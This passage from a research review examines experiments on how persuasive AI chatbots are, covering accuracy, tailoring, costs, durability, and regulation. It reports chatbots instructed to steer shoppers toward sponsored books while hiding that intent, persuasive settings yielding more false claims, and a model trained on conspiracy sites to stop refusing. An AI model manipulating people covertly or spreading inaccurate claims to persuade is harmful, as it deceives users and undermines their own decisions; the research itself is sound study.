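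The researchers did not assign the number of claims directly, so the prompts that produced more claims may also have differed in other ways. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment that gives more direct evidence, in which a model lost more than half of its persuasive effect when researchers told it to argue without facts or evidence. It is still unclear whether people weigh the facts (Chaiken's systematic processing) or just take a long list of them as a sign of a strong case (heuristic processing), and counting claims cannot settle this.

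Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the more persuasive settings usually lowered that share. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The errors are more likely a side effect of making so many claims, though they still misinform receivers.

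Dalmiere and colleagues had better results with training by imitation. In their experiment, 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. The researchers started with a small open model that refused few requests. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, which made it stop refusing to write persuasively, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other.

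Training on persuasive arguments raised opinion change by *d* = 0.30 over the conspiracy training alone, while the pairs added only 0.03. Imitation helped here but not in the larger study, possibly because the open models in that study had first trained on ordinary conversations.

Dalmiere and colleagues also found that texts by GPT-4 were no more persuasive than neutral ones (*d* = −0.01), but this result deserves little weight. Their follow-up analysis estimated that GPT-4's texts were more persuasive than the neutral ones among people with low, middle and high initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical overall averages. They also did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publish their plan before collecting data.

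### Channel: fixed texts and conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations to a fixed 200-word message from the same model. The conversations moved opinions 2.94 points more than the message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more). A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, did not detect such an advantage. They randomly assigned 915 Americans aged 45 to 75, with no reported history of colorectal cancer screening, to one of four groups. One group read an unrelated story, another read patient information written by experts, and a third read a single message written by GPT-4.1. The fourth talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counseling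 style that helps people find their own reasons to change. Everyone spent at least three minutes on the task.

Participants rated their intention to take a stool test on a 100-point scale. Compared with the unrelated story, the chatbot raised intention by 13.8 points, the single AI message by 12.9 and the expert text by 7.5. For colonoscopy, neither AI format did better than the expert text. Sehgal and colleagues did not measure how many people later got screened.

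The gap between the chatbot and the single message was small, but the chatbot could still have a modest advantage. For the stool test, the researchers treated a difference of less than 4.3 points as negligible, but the margin of error ran from 3.05 points in favor of the message to 4.82 in favor of the chatbot.

The two studies also differed in what they changed besides the format. Hackenburg and colleagues changed the amount of information, because a nine-minute conversation can contain many more facts than a 200-word message. The cancer trial set the same minimum time for both formats and adapted both to the person's age and gender, but it changed the source. People in the chatbot group knew they were talking to an AI, while those who read the single message did not know who had written it.

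### Receiver: tailoring the message

The most direct way to study receivers is to give different people the same message. Most AI researchers instead change the message to suit the person, so they are testing how well a message fits its receiver.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested tailoring and conversation. In two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each person's views on immigration or on politics in schools. Some people read a general message, and others read one tailored to their demographic and political characteristics. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with the model, which either argued directly or used motivational interviewing.

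Most versions moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the control groups. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the general message, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest version. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points but could have missed smaller ones. Hackenburg and colleagues did find a reliable benefit from personal information, but it was only 0.43 points.

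These results seem to conflict with *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), a review by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz. Tailored messages generally did better than generic ones in the research Teeny and Matz reviewed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026). *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, an early example, reported in 2024 that ChatGPT's tailored messages were more influential across studies with 1,788 people.

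Teeny and Matz sort studies by where the personal information comes from, what kind it is, how complex the tailoring is and how people receive the message. The kind of information may explain part of the conflict, because the 2024 studies matched messages to people's psychological profiles, while Argyle and colleagues used demographic and political characteristics. Demographic information may be too broad to be very useful, since people of the same age and gender can have different values.

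But Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models people's own explanations of their views, which are much more specific, and still found only a small benefit. Another possible reason is that a strong general argument leaves little for tailoring to add. Studies also differ in whether they measure attitude change or how persuasive people find a message. And in a conversation, even a chatbot without a profile gets information about people from what they write.

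### Models compared with human persuaders

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between models and people. On average, models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show an overall difference.

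The individual results varied widely around this average. About 76% of the variation was heterogeneity, meaning variation beyond what chance differences between samples would produce. If a model beat human writers by 0.2 in one setting and lost by 0.2 in another, the average difference would be zero, which would be a poor prediction for either setting. The seven studies covered political debates, vaccine messages, propaganda and a quiz, and their measures ranged from ratings of messages to the answers people chose.

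Together, differences in model, topic and format explained 82% of the variation between studies. But the researchers had to estimate five effects from only 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may therefore have fitted coincidences. It also ranked the GPT-3 family above GPT-4, which is another reason to doubt it. Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest model they found was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

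The comparison also does not quite fit the source category, because if readers don't know who wrote a text, replacing a human writer with a model changes the message but not the source.

### When the inputs affect each other

Hovland and Weiss could change the name on an article without changing its text. But a chatbot responds to what the person writes, so anything that affects the person's replies can also change the message.

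In the disclosure experiment, for example, the chatbot had no information about which label a person had seen, so it could not adapt to the label directly. But people who had seen the full disclosure argued back more and wrote slightly more messages, and the chatbot responded to what they wrote. The disclosure may have reduced persuasion partly by changing the conversation, as well as by making people more skeptical of the same arguments. Dalmiere and colleagues cite Marco Dehnert and Paul Mongeau's earlier argument that persuasiveness scores are not comparable between systems that differ in interactivity.

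Argyle and colleagues are more optimistic, comparing a language model to a well-trained assistant who can follow a different script with each group. Because the groups are chosen at random, any difference in results beyond sampling error must come from the feature the researchers changed. This also holds for the disclosure, which reduced persuasion by about seven points, whatever the mechanism. A regulator who wants to estimate the effect of requiring chatbots to disclose their intent can use that figure, at least for similar conversations.

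Random assignment does not show how much persuasion would have fallen if the chatbot had sent the same messages. Argyle and colleagues checked whether messages differed between versions by having a model summarize the main argument each person received, and the summaries were similar. But a one-sentence summary cannot show how many facts a message contained, which mattered a great deal in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

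Researchers could hold the text fixed by showing saved conversations to new people under different labels. This would be close to the 1951 design, but it would change the channel, because participants would read someone else's conversation instead of having their own.

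## From attitude change to manipulation risk, 2024 to 2026

Scholars, governments and industry leaders have warned that persuasive chatbots could undermine elections or steer consumers. Most of the experiments described so far show a chatbot changing people's survey answers within minutes, which supports only part of that argument. For elections or markets to be at risk, large numbers of people must have such conversations outside a study. The conversations must also move them more than the advertising and canvassing they already get, and the change must last until they vote or shop and then affect what they do. These conditions match the exposure, yielding, memory and action steps of McGuire's matrix.

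### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated exposure as well as yielding. They took these two steps from Zaller's receive-accept model, and so indirectly from McGuire's work, but did not cite the Yale program.

In the first experiment, with 5,198 people, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot. Compared with an unrelated video, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared a newer chatbot with real campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot did no better than the ads and was slightly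 worse on one of two measures.

People in a survey have to watch the ad, while a campaign has to pay for attention. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated

cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person ÷ net share of those people who change their minds.

For ads, Chen and colleagues used a price of $50 per 1,000 views on YouTube. They also asked twelve academics and campaign professionals what share of the survey effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest answer, 1%. For chatbots, they bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, with and without a $1 payment, and priced recruitment through the survey company Prolific. They assumed the chatbot would have its full survey effect in the real world.

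| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad with payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the two survey effects were discounted differently. If ads kept the median 14% of their survey effect, they would cost about $7 per persuaded person. To be cheaper, a chatbot would have to keep a share of its survey effect at least 48 times as large as the share an ad keeps. It may well keep a larger share, since someone who types replies is paying attention and a YouTube viewer may not be. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the chatbot keeps its full survey effect is probably too generous, because the transcripts suggested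 that people recruited through Meta were less engaged or harder to persuade.

Calling someone a "persuaded voter" because they now support in-state tuition also overstates the effect. Lenz found that newly adopted positions had little effect on how people voted, which is a reason to expect fewer changed votes than changed opinions.

Chen and colleagues still judged the risk limited in May 2025, mainly because few people accept an invitation to chat. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta ad, 73 wrote at least two messages. Prolific had only about 110,000 active American users, so chats there could persuade only about 5,500 people. If the people who clicked the Meta ad were as persuadable as survey participants, showing it to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000, more than the 21,000 the team expected from a month of YouTube ads.

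Chatbot use has grown since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people now talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

This growth does little for a campaign that still has to attract people to its own chatbot, but it matters more for a company that already has users. The company would pay only for computing, about $0.05 per conversation in the 2025 estimate, or $1 per persuaded person if the 5-point effect held. People who asked for help with something else might well be less persuaded. Even so, the difficulty of reaching people now protects the public better from outside campaigns than from chatbot developers or anyone who can pay to influence a popular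 chatbot's answers.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

A chatbot may also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told it to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) turned 40 Reddit posts on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into questions. They simulated 6,000 conversations in which a model played the user and one of five chatbots answered, sometimes with instructions to persuade and sometimes with almost no instructions. Another model checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

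The study found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies in the main analysis. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% and framing, or presenting information from a particular angle, in 34.3%. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Of the 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4% contained at least one technique.

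The figure is near 100% mostly because the list is so broad. A reply that gives a reason for its advice can count as a logical appeal, even if nothing in it is meant to change the user's mind. Because the users were simulated, the audit contains no evidence that anyone changed an opinion. Poungpeth and colleagues also warn that a message can use a technique without being persuasive.

Qwen3 relied more on affirmation and positive emotion, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence. Two people who ask the same question may therefore be influenced in different ways, depending on which chatbot they use, even if no campaign has paid to reach them.

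### Larger effects that mostly fade

Chatbots and campaign material were about equally persuasive in early 2025, but this may no longer be true. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, newer models and human persuaders held text conversations with UK adults about ten policy issues. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters on a 100-point scale, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

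The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. The result may not hold in doorstep or phone conversations, where people can talk faster than they type.

Most of the attitude change did not last. In the 2025 immigration experiment, the chatbot's effect on a five-point index fell from 0.36 to 0.21 after five weeks. The best long-term data come from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of their participants, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from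 zero.

Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, called the effects in two earlier studies durable, a description that fits the first weeks better than the following months. If the 13-point immigration effect faded to the same extent, a chatbot would cost roughly $125 to $190 per person still persuaded after ten months. The effects of ads also fade, so this estimate does not settle which method is cheaper.

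The elaboration likelihood model suggests that the AI's effect should fade faster than the humans', because its long, rapid messages leave people little time to think. But 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', though both figures are imprecise.

Some effects may last longer. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports no detectable decline after 14 days in people's recognition of the limits of their knowledge. But two weeks is a short follow-up, and people probably hear fewer arguments against humility than against a political position. The effects of repeated conversations might also accumulate. The dataset *Talk2AI* (2026) covers people who discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks, which should help researchers test this.

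### Petitions, donations and shopping

Chatbots can affect what people do as well as what they say. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

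The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. But the pattern fits the finding that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did.

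People can act without first changing their minds, which a strict reading of McGuire's chain does not allow. A safety test that measures only attitudes would miss this kind of influence.

In a separate experiment, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

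In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, while others talked with a chatbot. "Detection" in the table is the share of the books each participant named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

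| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format alone made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large one. Much of the persuasion consisted of playing down the unsponsored books. In the version without labels, the chatbot gave these books shorter, flatter descriptions than sponsored ones and added caveats to them far more often. The chatbot rarely made outright false claims.

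The label's apparent weakness is uncertain. The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to a reduction of about 12 points. The labeled and unlabeled versions also ran in separate rounds about two weeks apart. Still, most people who saw the warning chose a sponsored book, and a shopper cannot tell from a label on a product that the chatbot is playing down everything else.

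The book was free, so the experiment did not measure whether participants would have bought it. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 in place of the book, 30% to 39% kept the book, with no reliable differences between versions. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each version with a persuasive chatbot. Most people either did not mind the influence or did not value the alternative much more.

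### When a model plays the voter

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers have an incentive to test persuasion on another model instead. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested it on both people and a model, using the same topics. In the human experiment, 8,913 people discussed subjects such as nuclear energy and self-driving cars with models instructed to reverse their opinions. In the simulation, OpenAI's o4-mini played the person being persuaded, with starting opinions drawn from the human results.

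On average, the models moved the simulated voter in the intended direction in 76% of conversations, and real people in 51%. The simulation also ranked the models differently, so researchers can't correct its results just by lowering every score. GPT-4o was second from the bottom with people (43.5%) and second from the top with the simulated voter (89.5%). Across the nine models tested both ways, the rank correlation between the two sets of results is only about 0.5.

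Shanghai AI Lab proposed 60% as a "yellow line" above which a model needs extra safeguards. Only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed it with people, at 63.1%, while eight of ten models crossed it with the simulated voter.

The human scores have problems too. The experiment had no comparison group, and some people would have changed their answer without any persuasion. Unlike Hovland and Weiss's net change, the success rate also leaves out people who moved in the opposite direction. Subtracting them gives a net change of about 48 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (63% minus 15%) and 13 for Qwen 2.5-72B (41% minus 28%). This widens the gap between the two models from about 22 points to 35.

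Testing a model on a simulated voter is a cheap way to check whether it will argue for a position, and whether a new version does so more effectively against the same opponent. Such a test can also show how easily one AI agent might influence another. The scores don't measure how many people would change their minds, or exposure, memory or action outside the test. A 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, proposed training models to resist persuasion. That would help protect AI agents, but it does not make a model less persuasive to people.

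### How far people moved, and by what means

The Yale measures record how much people's attitudes changed, but not whether the persuasion was honest. A chatbot that uses accurate evidence to correct a false belief can get the same score as one that invents evidence to create a false belief.

Shanghai AI Lab's definition of persuasion and manipulation, which cites the 1953 book by Hovland, Janis and Kelley, inherits this problem. The definition mentions hidden or unfair influence but adds that "a significant opinion shift indicates successful persuasion and manipulation". By that measure, the shopping chatbot that hid its intent would look safer than the one that did not, because fewer people followed its advice.

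In 2024, Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, distinguished harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by its process. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when someone acts on a message, such as losing money. Process harm occurs when the means of persuasion undermine a person's ability to decide for themselves. They called an AI system rationally persuasive when it relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning, and manipulative when it exploits biases or misrepresents information. A manipulative message can therefore cause process harm even if it leads to a good decision.

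The distinction is hard to apply, because a long list of true facts can persuade people either because they weigh the facts or because they take the number of facts as a sign that the claim is right. Researchers need data on how people processed the message to tell which happened, and Hölbling and colleagues found that studies of language models almost never collect it.

Developers' safety frameworks have mostly focused on outcomes. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as a main risk category. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's "medium" rating for the o1 model relied mainly on people's judgments of how persuasive messages were, which are a poor guide to their actual effect. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities that its framework tracks and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added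 harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that could change beliefs and behavior enough to cause severe harm on a large scale, so a dishonest method alone does not meet it.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulation by AI systems based on both the techniques used and their effects. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

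The shopping chatbot that hid its intent plausibly meets the first conditions. But Article 5 probably would not apply, because an unwanted e-book is hardly a significant harm, though consumer law might. Article 5 could apply if the same technique were used to sell loans or medical treatment. A chatbot that openly argues for a policy with accurate evidence falls outside the ban, no matter how many people it persuades.

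### Is persuasion by argument good news?

Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, welcomes the finding that models persuade mainly with facts and arguments, and takes it as a sign that people respond to reasons. He compares chatbots to books, which could always contain lies. He expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable, and to hear the other side from other sources, if not from other chatbots.

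One reply is that the more persuasive chatbots in the large 2025 study were usually less accurate. Stafford accepts this and compares the models' behavior to "bullshit" in the philosophical sense, where a speaker cares how a claim sounds but not whether it is true.

A stronger reply comes from the 2026 contest with debaters, where the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. If people cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong, they have little reason to trust it less, at least until someone else corrects the error.

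But this does not show that AI makes people worse informed overall. Some models in the contest were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Whether a conversation with a chatbot leaves someone better informed therefore depends on the model and on what they would otherwise have read or heard.
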